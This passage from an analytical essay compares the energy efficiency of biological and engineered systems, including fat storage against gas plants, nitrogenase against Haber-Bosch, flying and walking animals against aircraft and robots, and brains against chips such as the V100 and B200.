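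The filter is stricter for some machines than for others. Dialysis survived a gap of 2 to 3 orders of magnitude because the machine can stay outside the body and the patient can visit it a few times a week. Solar panels compete with power stations rather than leaves, so companies build them even though plants recover the energy used in their own construction more than 100 times faster than panels do. The bias is therefore strongest for implants, and only one of Christiano's three organ rows covers an implant, because he groups the liver's storage of energy with chemical plants.

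How much the bias matters also depends on the forecast. Estimating how far engineers trail evolution today requires counting the machines that nobody has built. The bias does less harm when forecasting how efficient a new kind of machine will be when it first becomes useful, because that machine will also have to be good enough for somebody to build.

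## Fat stores, fertiliser and the cost of building tissue

The liver is the only organ that Christiano compared with a chemical plant instead of a medical device. It turns surplus sugar into fat that the body can store for months, much as engineers use spare electricity to make fuel. Cells and factories also both make ammonia from air. Factories run these processes about as efficiently as cells, and sometimes more efficiently, but they can take far more energy to build.

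### Making fat and making gas

For the engineered side of the comparison, Christiano combined two kinds of industrial plant. A power-to-gas plant uses electricity to make hydrogen, then turns it into methane, the main ingredient of natural gas. A liquefaction plant chills the methane into a liquid, because as a gas it takes up too much room to match fat as a long-term energy store.

He took a price of $800 per kilowatt of power-to-gas capacity. At his usual $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, that converts to about 15,000 kilowatt-hours, so the plant must run for about 15,000 hours to store as much energy as it took to build. A liquefaction plant costs about $500 for each tonne of gas it can handle in a year, equivalent to 10,000 kilowatt-hours. A tonne of gas contains about 15,000 kilowatt-hours, so in eight months, or about 6,000 hours, the plant liquefies gas containing as much energy as the plant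 took to build. Together the two plants need roughly 20,000 hours, a little over two years.

Christiano made a "wild guess" that 20% of the liver's machinery can turn sugar into fat, and assumed that this part stores at most 1,000 kilocalories a day. A liver made entirely of such machinery would then store at most 5,000 kilocalories a day. He estimated that building a liver takes about 2,500 kilocalories, which this liver would store in about 12 hours.

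The gas plants therefore take about 1,700 times as long as the liver to repay their construction, a gap of 3.2 OOM. The summary table gives 2 OOM, and Christiano does not explain the difference. Changing his assumptions one at a time shows how much the gap depends on them.

| Assumptions | Liver (hours) | Gas plants (hours) | Plants' gap (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's figures | 12 | 20,000 | 3.2 worse |
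| Also: liver tissue at the measured cost of growth | 23 | 20,000 | 2.9 worse |
| Also: making 1,000 kilocalories of fat a day takes the whole liver | 116 | 20,000 | 2.2 worse |
| Also: the plants' price overstates their energy tenfold | 116 | 2,000 | 1.2 worse |

The 2 in the table is thus a reasonable summary of a very uncertain comparison. The error could also go the other way. Christiano estimates that turning electricity into chemical energy is about 40% efficient. If the $800 buys a kilowatt of electricity input rather than a kilowatt of gas output, the plants need more than twice as long.

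Once both systems exist, the difference between them is small. *The energy cost of growth* (Waterlow, 1981), a paper for a United Nations consultation on human food needs, gives a theoretical figure of 0.15 kilocalories used for each kilocalorie of carbohydrate that the body stores as fat, an efficiency of 87%. Plants need about 3.3 grams of sugar to make a gram of fat (Bathe, Leong and colleagues, 2022, *Respiratory energy demands and scope for demand expansion and destruction*), which works out at an efficiency of about 76%. Both efficiencies are roughly twice the 40% for electricity and gas, a gap of 0.3 OOM.

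Even this gap depends on the starting points, since the liver begins with sugar and the gas plant with electricity. If both sides start from sunlight, a 25% efficient solar panel feeding a 40% efficient process stores 10% of the light's energy. A crop that converts 1% to 2% of sunlight into sugar, followed by an animal or plant that turns the sugar into fat, stores between 0.8% and 1.7%. The engineered route then stores 6 to 13 times as much. Animals often avoid converting sugar by storing fat from their diet, which Waterlow notes takes almost no energy.

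### Making ammonia

All living things need nitrogen for their proteins. Nitrogen makes up 78% of the air, but most organisms cannot use it in that form because the two atoms in each molecule hold together very tightly. The only organisms that can convert nitrogen gas into usable compounds such as ammonia, a process called nitrogen fixation, are certain microbes with an enzyme called nitrogenase. Some of them live in nodules on the roots of plants such as beans and clover, which feed them sugar in return. Chemists learned to fix nitrogen in the early 20th century with the Haber-Bosch process. *How can we possibly resolve the planet's nitrogen dilemma?* (Matassa, Boeckx and colleagues, 2022) credits the resulting fertiliser with more than half of the protein in people's food. Christiano did not include the pair of nitrogenase and Haber-Bosch.

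Both methods attach hydrogen to nitrogen. The reaction between the two gases releases heat, but the molecules must get over an energy barrier of about 420 kilojoules per mole, according to *Diazotrophs for Lowering Nitrogen Pollution Crises*. A Haber-Bosch plant makes hydrogen from natural gas and passes it with nitrogen over an iron catalyst at more than 500°C and 100 times atmospheric pressure, according to *The Conversion of Carbon Monoxide and Carbon Dioxide by Nitrogenases*. Nitrogenase works at the temperature of the soil. For each molecule of nitrogen, it uses eight electrons and 16 molecules of ATP, the cell's immediate source of energy. Six of the electrons go into the ammonia, and the other two are wasted on making a molecule of hydrogen.

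A fair comparison counts the fuel each process uses, natural gas for the factory and sugar for the cell. Bathe and colleagues assume that a plant can get 28 ATP from a molecule of sugar, or about 11.5 carrier molecules that each deliver two electrons. Fixing one molecule of nitrogen takes 16 ATP and 4 carriers, so it uses 16/28 + 4/11.5, or 0.92, molecules of sugar. At the 15.8 megajoules per kilogram that Matassa and colleagues use for carbohydrate, this is 93 megajoules per kilogram of nitrogen. In living cells, the enzyme may need as many as 40 ATP, which raises the energy to 180 megajoules per kilogram.

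The factory figures come from a 2008 survey of 93 plants by the fertiliser industry's international association, IFA (2009). The average plant used 36.6 gigajoules per tonne of ammonia, and the ten best used 28 to 33. Ammonia is 82% nitrogen by weight, so dividing by 0.82 gives the energy per kilogram of nitrogen.

| Method | Energy per kilogram of nitrogen (megajoules) | Lead of the average factory (OOM) |
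|---|---|---|
| Minimum: the energy in the hydrogen | 26 | – |
| Haber-Bosch, ten best plants | 34–40 | – |
| Haber-Bosch, average plant | 45 | – |
| Nitrogenase, 16 ATP | 93 | 0.3 |
| Nitrogenase, 40 ATP | 180 | 0.6 |
| Root nodules | 200 | 0.7 |
| Free-living bacteria | 790–1,580 | 1.2–1.6 |

The figures for root nodules, free-living bacteria and the minimum are from Matassa and colleagues. Factories beat every natural method in the table, though they beat the enzyme itself by less than one order of magnitude.

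*Catalyst screening for electrochemical ammonia synthesis*, a 2026 review, reaches the opposite conclusion. It gives 244 kilojoules per mole of ammonia for nitrogenase and 520 for Haber-Bosch. But 244 is almost exactly the energy in the ATP alone, at about 30 kilojoules per mole of ATP and eight ATP per molecule of ammonia. The enzyme also needs electrons, which carry roughly as much energy as the same number of electrons in hydrogen. They add about 480 kilojoules, which brings the enzyme's total to about 720, higher than the factory's.

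The gap is small mainly because any way of making ammonia must supply at least the energy held in its hydrogen, about 26 megajoules per kilogram of nitrogen. The average factory uses 1.7 times that, so no organism could be more than 1.7 times as efficient. The process also requires little fine structure, because gas flows over a bed of catalyst that engineers can make as large and as hot as they like. Matassa and colleagues estimate that a cubic metre of Haber-Bosch reactor fixes 120 kilograms of nitrogen a day, while a cubic metre of root nodules fixes 0.75, a difference of 2.2 OOM.

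Factories have not always used less energy than root nodules to fix nitrogen. The Birkeland–Eyde process, which passed air through an electric arc, needed 2.4 to 3.1 megajoules per mole of nitrogen, according to *Mechanistic insights into the non-equilibrium thermodynamics of nitrogen fixation via acoustic cavitation*. That is 170 to 220 megajoules per kilogram, about the same as root nodules, before counting the fuel burned to generate the electricity. Haber-Bosch cut this about fivefold. Progress since then has been slower, as one would expect near a lower limit. A typical plant built in 2014 used 30% less energy per tonne than one built 40 years earlier, according to IFA's *Fertilizer facts* (2014), an improvement of 0.15 orders of magnitude.

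### Who pays for the energy

Fertiliser makers have much stronger reasons to save energy than makers of dialysis machines. Nitrogen fertiliser cost about €0.70 (roughly $0.78) per kilogram of nitrogen in 2015. Matassa and colleagues put the fuel needed at 40 megajoules (11 kilowatt-hours) per kilogram. At the $0.03 per kilowatt-hour that Christiano gives for energy at its source, that fuel cost about $0.33, over two fifths of the price. When fossil fuel prices rose in 2022, nitrogen fertiliser prices rose three- to fivefold.

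Converting price to energy works well here because energy is such a large share of the price. At $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, $0.78 converts to about 56 megajoules, only 1.4 times the fuel the factory burned. This total also covers wages, profits and the cost of building the factory, and it is still less than a third of the energy root nodules use. A Haber-Bosch plant makes so much ammonia over its lifetime that the energy used to build it hardly affects the result.

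Getting nitrogen also takes plants a lot of energy. Bathe and colleagues calculated how much grain a maize crop would lose if it got 120 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare from bacteria around its roots instead of from nitrate in the soil, and fed the bacteria sugar that would otherwise have gone into the grain. In the most efficient case, the crop lost 0.5 tonnes of its 11.2-tonne yield. In the least efficient, where the bacteria's enzyme needed 40 ATP and used only a quarter of the sugar that the roots released, it lost 79%. Natural selection should therefore strongly favour an enzyme that uses less energy.

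Evolution and engineering therefore put nearly the same weight on saving energy in this case. Part of the factory's lead still comes from being able to run at 500°C, since a bacterium has to use ATP to do what the factory does with heat, pressure and a catalyst.

### What tissue costs to grow

The liver quickly makes up for the energy used to build it because tissue takes little energy to make. Christiano's general estimate is about 1 kilocalorie per gram, or roughly 1 kilowatt-hour per kilogram. He started with the energy in the tissue's fats and proteins and added 15% to 30% for making those molecules. He suspected the estimate was too low, but by less than an order of magnitude.

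Nutrition researchers have directly measured how much energy it takes to build tissue. They record the energy growing children or animals take in and the weight they gain, then work out how much extra energy goes with each extra gram. Waterlow's paper, which Christiano links to, lists six such studies of children, most of whom were recovering from malnutrition. The estimates range from 3.5 to 7.1 kilocalories per gram and average 5.0. Butte, Wong and Garza (1989), in *Energy cost of growth during infancy*, followed 20 healthy babies and found 4.8 to 5.7. Adamczak, McHuron and colleagues (2023), in *Growth in marine mammals*, estimated 14 to 24 kilojoules per gram (3.4 to 5.7 kilocalories) for three species.

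Fat accounts for much of the difference from Christiano's figure. It makes up about a quarter of the weight that growing children gain, but much less of organs such as the heart and kidneys. Lean tissue is about 20% protein and 5% fat, and measurements on pigs and lambs put the total energy needed for growth at 8.7 kilocalories per gram of protein and 12.0 per gram of fat. Growing a gram of lean tissue therefore takes 0.20 × 8.7 + 0.05 × 12.0, or about 2.3 kilocalories.

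| What the figure counts | Kilowatt-hours per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Christiano's round figure | 1 |
| Energy stored in lean tissue | 1.9 |
| Total energy to grow lean tissue | 2.7 |
| Total energy for a child's weight gain, about a quarter of it fat | 5.8 |
| All the food a six-month-old eats, per kilogram gained | 58 |

Christiano's round figure is about 0.4 OOM too low for organs. For the kidney and the liver, he used a slightly higher figure, 1.5 kilocalories per gram, so correcting that figure narrows those gaps by only 0.2 OOM.

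The last row of the table matters more. By Waterlow's figures, a six-month-old baby uses about 6% of its food energy for growth, and most of the rest keeps it alive while it grows. Whether to count this upkeep is debatable. An engineered device's price includes the wages that feed and house the people who made it, so a strict comparison might include a growing body's upkeep too. The same issue applies to human pregnancy, which uses 24 times as much energy as the newborn's body contains, according to a Monash University study reported in Popular Science's *Making babies may take 10 times more energy than we thought*.

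Animals can also evolve to build tissue with less energy when its quality matters less. *Link between Energy Investment in Biosynthesis and Proteostasis* (Iromini, Tang and colleagues, 2023) compared caterpillars of the painted lady butterfly with young Turkestan cockroaches. The cockroaches use about 6.9 kilojoules to build each gram of dry tissue, not counting the energy that stays in it, which is typical of animals. The caterpillars use 0.34, about a twentieth as much, and grow about 30 times as fast. The researchers suggest that the caterpillars save energy by tolerating more faulty proteins, since they will break down much of their tissue when they turn into butterflies. Consistent with this, the caterpillars' gut cells had much less active machinery for destroying faulty proteins. When the researchers exposed gut cells to a damaging chemical, 11% to 12% of the caterpillars' cells began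 to self-destruct, compared with 0.25% of the cockroaches'.

### Ingredients and assembly

Christiano puts the energy needed to make materials at 1 kilowatt-hour per kilogram for simple ones and about 20 for aluminium or PVC. Tissue takes 3 to 6, which is not especially low. However, cells use far less energy than factories to arrange matter.

Christiano separates the cost of a product's raw ingredients from the cost of putting them together. When comparing finished products, such as a solar panel and a leaf, he prefers to compare total costs. When comparing methods of manufacture, he would leave out the ingredients on both sides. For a body, this means assuming it receives all the fats and amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) it needs. He expects this to widen the gap by about one order of magnitude, with most of the body's remaining cost coming from linking amino acids into proteins.

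His estimate is about right. A cell spends four ATP on each link between amino acids, according to *ATP requirements for growth reveal the bioenergetic impact of mitochondrial symbiosis*. A gram of protein contains about 9 millimoles of these links, so linking them takes about 36 millimoles of ATP. A cell gets 28 ATP from each molecule of sugar, so this requires about 0.9 kilocalories of sugar, a tenth of the 8.7 kilocalories that a gram of protein takes in total.

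Biologists disagree about how much energy to count for the ingredients. The paper on ATP requirements disputes an influential estimate by Michael Lynch and Georgi Marinov of 23.5 ATP for each amino acid. It argues that the figure for the bacterium *E. coli* is about 0.3, and that the higher one would require the cell to use almost four times as much energy as it does. Lynch has defended the calculation, and a 2026 reply, *Demand-only energetics at 120 ATP per glucose*, rejects his defence. The dispute hardly affects estimates of the energy needed for assembly.

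Cells also assemble their parts using only a few times the physical minimum energy. Ortega-Arzola, Higgins and Cockell (2024), in *The minimum energy required to build a cell*, calculated the least energy needed to join a cell's building blocks into proteins, DNA, RNA and membranes. For a mammalian cell, a yeast cell, *E. coli* and a synthetic bacterium with very few genes, this minimum was between 310 and 355 joules per gram of dry matter. *E. coli* uses about 0.035 moles of ATP per gram as it grows, or roughly 1,000 joules, which is about three times the minimum.

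The mammalian cell's complexity adds almost nothing to the energy needed to build each gram of it. A ribosome, which makes the cell's proteins, adds one amino acid at a time in the order that a gene specifies. Each link takes about the same energy whether the finished protein is an elaborate enzyme or a useless tangle. Most proteins then fold by themselves, as the constant jostling of molecules moves them into their most stable form, and many parts join together in the same way, so the cell doesn't need a separate tool to put each piece in place.

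In a factory, workers and machines usually have to position, align and check parts from outside, and smaller parts require more precise and expensive equipment. Christiano thinks that people can make complex structures cheaply only in special domains where they have driven costs down. Printing is an example, because a press lays down a whole page of detail at once, but it can make only flat patterns and cannot make another press. A growing tissue makes more of the machinery that built it, so the energy and material used to build that machinery are spread over everything the tissue makes.

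Christiano's manufacturing cost ratios are typically about 6 OOM. Converting prices into energy might account for 1 of these. Counting all of a growing infant's food, instead of only the energy in its tissue, would remove about another 1.5. Even with both adjustments, which favour the engineers, factories would remain about 3.5 OOM behind biology.

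## Animals, aircraft and walking robots

Christiano based his figure of 2 OOM for movement on a few notes about actuators (parts such as muscles and motors that produce movement), not on a calculation. The smallest drone he found was 40 mm across, and the smallest flying insect was 0.15 mm. An industrial robot arm weighing 20 kg could lift 5 kg, while a human arm weighing 4 kg can lift 20 kg. These are gaps of 2.4 OOM in size and 1.3 OOM in lifting ability per kilogram, but neither measures energy use. Christiano noted that better metrics exist. On the usual measure of energy used for movement, good aircraft and walking robots are less than 1 OOM behind animals.

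### Cost of transport

That measure is the **cost of transport**, the power something uses divided by its weight times its speed:

cost of transport = P / (m × g × v)

The cost of transport is P ÷ (mgv), where P is power in watts, m is mass in kilograms, g is the strength of gravity (9.81 newtons per kilogram) and v is speed in metres per second. A lower figure is better. If a 70-kilogram person uses about 330 watts of food energy while walking at 1.3 metres per second, their weight is 70 × 9.81, or 687 newtons, and their cost of transport is 330 ÷ (687 × 1.3), or 0.37. Walking one metre takes as much energy as a perfect machine would need to lift the person 37 centimetres.

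Dividing energy use by weight and distance lets us compare a person with an airliner, but size and speed still affect the result. Small animals need more energy for their weight. A formula fitted to measurements of running mammals and birds gives about 3.5 for a 100-gram animal at 1 metre per second, and about 0.4 for a 44-kilogram animal at 3 metres per second. Moving very slowly also takes a lot of energy per metre, because the body uses energy just to stay alive and upright. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) therefore groups a 33-kilogram robot's walks by the speed it actually reached before comparing their energy use.

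### Flight

For flight, the cost of transport is 1 divided by the product of 9.81 and AI Impacts' figure for mass times distance per unit of energy. The table uses AI Impacts' middle estimates and leaves out the solar-powered Airbus Zephyr S.

| Flyer | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m per joule) | Cost of transport | Distance per energy (metres per kilojoule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 0.05 | 240 |
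| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus A320 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.0078 |
| P-51 Mustang, a Second World War fighter | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.083 |
| Gossamer Albatross, a human-powered aircraft | 0.32 | 0.32 | 3.3 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 0.49 | 350,000 |
| Vickers Vimy, a bomber from 1918 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.038 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm, a model aircraft | 0.12 | 0.85 | 32 |
| Paramotor, a paraglider with a propeller | 0.079 | 1.3 | 0.36 |
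| Wright Model B | 0.078 | 1.3 | 0.16 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 2.4 | 0.13 |

When efficiency is adjusted for weight, the albatross beats every machine in the table, but four of the machines beat the butterfly. The albatross is about 3.6 times (0.6 orders of magnitude) as efficient as the airliner. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) estimates that the factor is between 2 and 8.

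Both animals travel farther per unit of energy than any of the machines, and the butterfly travels 3,000 to 20,000 times as far as the model aircraft. This is mostly an effect of size. By these figures the 747 weighs about 290 tonnes, 480 million times as much as a 0.6-gram butterfly, but it uses only about 170 million times as much energy per metre.

Aircraft improved quickly at first. The Wright Flyer of 1903 was 1.7 OOM less efficient than the albatross. The Vickers Vimy was four times as efficient as the Flyer, and the 747-400, which entered service some 70 years later, was 3.6 times as efficient as the Vimy. To fly at all, early aircraft needed enough power for their weight. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that flying machines arrived soon after engines matched bird muscle on this measure. He guessed this before looking up the figures,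 then found that the Wright Flyer's motor was close to bird muscle. The Flyer could therefore fly even though it used about 50 times as much energy for its weight as an albatross.

### Sunlight and wind

The Zephyr's score of 111.7 kilogram-metres per joule, which changed AI Impacts' verdict, comes from AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022). The calculation divides a flight of 56,000 kilometres by the energy in 24 kilograms of batteries, about 10.4 kilowatt-hours. That counts only a single charge, although the aircraft's solar panels recharged the batteries every day. The page also gives the flight's length as 26 days, but the US Army announcement it quotes gives 26 days as the previous record and 1,500 hours, or about 62 days, as the length of the new flight.

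The Zephyr's figures can be roughly corrected by assuming that it used one full charge in each 12-hour night, which means it drew about 870 watts. At that power, 1,500 hours of flight takes about 1,300 kilowatt-hours. The 75-kilogram aircraft would then have scored about 0.9 kilogram-metres per joule, a cost of transport of 0.11. That is better than the airliners but 2.5 times worse than the albatross. It would have flown about 12 metres per kilojoule, less than the model aircraft. The 2020 conclusion that evolution mostly won should therefore still hold, at least on these two measures.

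If the sunlight were left out, the Zephyr's score would measure endurance, because each extra day in the air would lengthen the flight while the energy counted stayed at one charge. One argument for leaving it out is that AI Impacts also left out the energy that albatrosses and butterflies take from the wind.

The missing wind energy matters a great deal for the animals. Fernandez (2020), in *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight*, combined an average ground speed of 12 metres per second with power use of about 50 watts, only 2.35 times the bird's resting rate. An albatross gliding in still air covers about 20 metres for each metre of height lost, so staying level takes mechanical work per metre equal to a twentieth of its weight. If its muscles are 20% efficient, the figure Christiano gives for a human arm, its cost of transport without wind would be about 0.25, worse than the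 747's 0.17.

Butterflies gain even more from moving air. *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* (Fernandez, AI Impacts, 2020) assumes that a soaring monarch uses little more energy than a resting one. In the best case, the monarch soars 85% of the time, as observers recorded on one particularly favourable day, and flies 595 metres per joule. In the worst case, it flaps hard half of the time and flies 108 metres per joule. These figures are very rough, partly because the estimate of the energy used in flapping comes from another species. A monarch that flapped all the way at cruising speed would fly about 143 metres per joule, a cost of transport of 1.2, which is close to that of the Wright Model B.

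An albatross's long wings evolved partly to exploit the wind, so its overall score reflects good design for life over the Southern Ocean. It is much weaker evidence of whether a bird's muscles and wings are better than an airliner's engines and wings.

### Walking and running

Some robots now use less energy to walk or run than people do. Ranger, which walked 65 kilometres in 31 hours on one battery charge, had a minimum cost of transport of 0.19, according to *Zippy* (2025). In *RAIBO2*, Lee, Youm and colleagues (2025) reported 0.25 for the four-legged robot of that name, which they built at KAIST, a South Korean university, and 0.37 for a human. RAIBO2 finished a hilly marathon in 4 hours and 20 minutes in November 2024 on a single battery charge, using 1.28 kilowatt-hours.

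Humanoid robots usually have a higher cost of transport. *X2-N* (2026) describes one that can switch between feet and wheels. In a test at 0.6 metres per second, its cost of transport was 1.0 on foot and 0.5 on wheels. Only 28% of the electricity it used on foot became mechanical work. Comparing the robot with the 0.37 figure is somewhat unfair to it, because a person walking that slowly would also have a cost of transport above 0.37.

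As with dialysis machines, a fair comparison counts the fuel burned to generate the robots' electricity. The third column of the table includes this fuel, with electricity generated at 40% efficiency.

| Walker or runner | Cost of transport | Counting fuel | Gap to a person, counting fuel (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.37 | 0.37 | – |
| Ranger | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.1 worse |
| RAIBO2 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.2 worse |
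| X2-N on wheels | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.5 worse |
| X2-N on foot | 1.00 | 2.50 | 0.8 worse |

A robot 100 times less efficient than a person would have a cost of transport of 37, or about 15 measured in electricity. Even Honda's ASIMO, an inefficient humanoid robot from the 2000s, had a figure of only about 3.

Animals have a much larger lead in how far they can travel without refuelling. A person carrying 10 kilograms of body fat has enough energy to walk over 1,000 kilometres, while RAIBO2's largest battery would take it about 67 kilometres. At the 2025 Beijing half-marathon for robots, the winning humanoid's team changed the robot's batteries three times, according to Stuff (2025). SA Instrumentation & Control's *Humanoid robots are moving faster* (2026) reports that battery changes at the 2026 race took about ten seconds.

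Robots have also become much faster. The robot that won the 2025 half-marathon took 2 hours and 40 minutes. In April 2026, a humanoid from the phone maker Honor finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, nearly seven minutes faster than the human record, according to Live Science's *Humanoid robots have outpaced human runners in the half-marathon* (2026). In August, another humanoid, Tiangong Ultra, ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, according to Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?*. Bolt's record is 9.58 seconds. Tiangong Ultra averaged about 42 kilometres per hour, still less than half a cheetah's top speed.

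### Better parts, worse runners

In *Why animals can outrun robots* (2024), Burden, Libby and colleagues asked why animals were ahead of robots in range, agility and robustness (the ability to keep going when the ground or the runner's own body changes). They divided a runner into five subsystems and compared the best natural and engineered versions of each. For runners heavier than a kilogram, they found roughly the following.

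| Subsystem | Engineering matches or leads on | Biology leads on |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | Power per kilogram (batteries); speed of refuelling (petrol) | Energy stored per kilogram |
| Frame | Stiffness, strength and energy returned for a given weight | – |
| Actuators | Power per kilogram; efficiency | Turning force per kilogram, unless the motor has special gears |
| Sensors | Sensitivity; number of light sensors | Number of touch and stretch sensors |
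| Control | Signal capacity, signal delay and computing speed | Number of neurons and connections |

Engineering matches or beats biology on 12 of these 16 measures. Carbon fibre is about ten times as strong as bone for its weight. Electric motors can be more than 90% efficient, while muscle fibres in most animals are closer to 30%. Nerves delay signals at least 1,000 times as long as network cables do. Biology's clearest lead is in stored energy, since fat delivers about 50 times as much useful energy per kilogram as a battery. People also have about 250,000 touch and stretch receptors, far more than any robot.

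The count slightly overstates the engineers' success, because one running robot cannot combine all the parts that outperform an animal's. Batteries deliver a lot of power but store little energy. Petrol stores far more, but an engine wastes about three quarters of it, and fat delivers more than twice as much energy per kilogram.

Burden and colleagues concluded that the animals' lead comes partly from their parts but mostly from how those parts work together. They imagined a runner built from the best parts, with fat for fuel, carbon-fibre bones, muscles, sensors all over its body, fast cables and an enormous neural network. They suspected that engineers still could not make it run as well as an animal, even in a simulation where nothing broke, which would mean that the difficulty lies in combining the parts.

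They gave four reasons why this is hard. Engineers lack good measures of agility and robustness. Improving one part can make another worse. Parts can interact in unexpected ways, which engineers often discover only by building the whole machine. There are too many possible combinations to test them all. Meanwhile, manufacturers developed most of the parts for cheap mass production, without running in mind.

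In the blog post *Why can animals outrun robots?*, Burden (2024) wrote that the review "definitively answers the question". That seems too strong, because the argument rests on a thought experiment nobody has run. The large difference in brain size might matter more than Burden and colleagues allow, though they point out that some parasitic wasps can fly, feed and find hosts with fewer than 400 neurons.

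RAIBO2 is better evidence for their view, because its designers got large gains from tuning familiar kinds of parts together. At its most efficient speed, 3 metres per second, the robot drew about 300 watts. The motors and their electronics lost 68% of this as heat. Friction, slipping and the impact of the feet took 23%, and the computer, sensors and other basic systems took 10%. Raising the gear ratio reduces the current the motors need, but makes each foot harder to stop, so the foot loses more energy when it hits the ground. Straighter legs reduce the load on the motors, but make slipping harder to prevent. Lee and colleagues adjusted the gears, legs, circuits and gait to balance these effects. They estimated that the robot could travel about three times as far per unit of battery capacity as other four-legged robots.

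The result of a comparison with nature therefore depends on whether it covers single parts or whole machines and animals. A power station and an electric motor together turn about 36% of the energy in fuel into movement. A muscle is about 21% efficient, if cells turn 70% of the energy in fat into ATP and muscle fibres turn 30% of that into work. Yet every robot in the table above needs more fuel than animals do, the opposite of what a comparison of only motors and muscles would suggest.

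### What birds, airlines and robots pay for

Range and fuel matter to both birds and airlines. An albatross that spends less energy on a long flight can bring more food to its chick, and fuel makes up roughly a quarter of an airline's costs. Birds and aircraft also carry their fuel, which can be more than 40% of a 747-400's takeoff weight, so needing less fuel makes them lighter and saves still more. Cost of transport is therefore one of the fairest measures in this set of comparisons, judged by whether both sides are optimized for the same thing.

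A faster aircraft can make more trips with the same crew, and passengers will pay to arrive sooner. A 747 flies about 20 times as fast as an albatross, which has little use for such speed. Airlines also earn money only from passengers and cargo, which make up at most about a fifth of takeoff weight, whereas an albatross mainly has to move itself. The 0.6 OOM gap is thus between a bird adapted to save energy and an aircraft designed to save both energy and time. Distance per unit of energy is a worse measure because it favors small fliers, and airlines have no reason to want tiny aircraft.

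AI Impacts also warned that neither evolution nor engineers optimized any of the flyers it compared purely for the two measures it used. The paramotor, for example, was competing for a record open only to paramotors, and the Gossamer Albatross had to carry the person who powered it. Both evolved and engineered flyers could probably do much better if they were optimized for those measures.

The pressure to save energy varies between robot projects. Racing teams care about finishing time, and a ten-second battery change adds very little to it. Lee and colleagues set out to save energy, and their robot came within 0.2 OOM of a person. X2-N's designers wanted a robot that could climb stairs, roll and handle objects, and it was 0.8 OOM behind when walking. These different goals probably explain some of the gap, although balancing on two legs is also harder than balancing on four.

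Robots can move more like animals when engineers penalize energy use. In *ECO* (2026), researchers trained a small humanoid to walk while keeping its energy use low. They did not specify how it should hold its legs, but it learned to walk with straighter knees and less bouncing than it did under two other control methods. People also save energy by walking with straight knees.

RAIBO2 had a large advantage over an animal because it did not have to see where it was going. Krywko reports in *Watch a robot dog run a marathon faster than the average human* that it carried a camera but no software to interpret the road, and that a person steered it remotely. Lee expects a more autonomous robot to use more power, and the team is working on smaller networks and sensors to limit this. The increase could be large, since a single V100 chip at full power would double the energy the robot uses to run.

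## Brains and computer chips

Unlike the output of a heart pump or a solar panel, a brain's computation can't be measured directly, so comparing brains with chips requires estimating how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do the same things. In Christiano's table, chips are 1 to 2 orders of magnitude (OOM) behind the brain on FLOP/s per watt and 4 OOM behind on the energy needed to make them. For a chip on sale in 2026, the gap in FLOP/s per watt is about 1 OOM if we keep his estimate for the brain. Other serious estimates of the brain's FLOP/s would put the same chip anywhere from 1 OOM ahead to 3 OOM behind.

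### Christiano's calculation

Christiano estimated that Nvidia's V100 chip, launched in 2017, performs about 50 trillion FLOP/s on 300 watts, or about 0.17 trillion FLOP per joule (one watt for one second). He assumed that a brain performs 1,000 trillion FLOP/s on 20 watts, or 50 trillion FLOP per joule. On these figures, the brain is about 300 times as efficient as the chip, a gap of 2.5 orders of magnitude.

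He thought this overstated the brain's lead by about an order of magnitude. The V100 moves a lot of data for each FLOP, and he expected that a chip could do almost ten times as much arithmetic with the same data traffic and still simulate something like a brain. The V100 figure is also for 16-bit numbers, but he thought 8 bits suited the brain's operations better and counted this as a factor of 4. He called 1,000 trillion FLOP/s an aggressive figure for the brain and gave a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

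Applied in full, these corrections multiply to between about 30 and 300, which would leave the chip between ten times worse than the brain and equal to it. Christiano made a smaller correction, with a best guess that silicon itself was about 1.5 OOM less efficient than the brain and that chips lost the other 1 OOM because their computation was arranged to be easy to program.

### Chips on sale in 2026

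A newer chip's speed in FLOP/s depends on how many binary digits (bits) it uses for each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but take less energy to multiply. Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip that draws up to 1,000 watts, has a peak speed of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. The speed doubles with 8-bit numbers and doubles again with 4-bit ones.

| Chip and number format | Trillion FLOP/s | Watts | Trillion FLOP per joule | Gap to Christiano's brain (OOM) |
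|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 16-bit, Christiano's figure | 50 | 300 | 0.17 | 2.5 worse |
| V100, 16-bit, Nvidia's peak figure | 125 | 300 | 0.42 | 2.1 worse |
| B200, 16-bit | 2,250 | 1,000 | 2.25 | 1.3 worse |
| B200, 8-bit | 4,500 | 1,000 | 4.5 | 1.0 worse |
| B200, 4-bit | 9,000 | 1,000 | 9 | 0.7 worse |
| B200, 8-bit, whole server, counting fuel | 4,500 | 4,500 | 1.0 | 1.7 worse |

The last row estimates the fuel needed to run the chip, as earlier sections did for dialysis machines and robots. An eight-chip B200 server draws up to 14.3 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip, including power for fans, memory and ordinary processors. A power station that is 40% efficient burns about 4.5 kilowatts of fuel to supply each chip's share.

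Christiano based his guess that the gap was closing by 1 OOM every five years on a Celeron processor from 2000, which did 500 million FLOP/s on 20 watts. That is nearly 4 OOM fewer FLOP per joule than the V100, though he reduced the improvement to 3 OOM. Progress since the V100 has been slower. With 16-bit numbers, the B200 does about five times as many FLOP per joule as the V100 did at peak performance some seven years earlier, an improvement of 0.7 OOM. Switching to 8-bit numbers adds another 0.3 OOM.

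### How much computation a brain does

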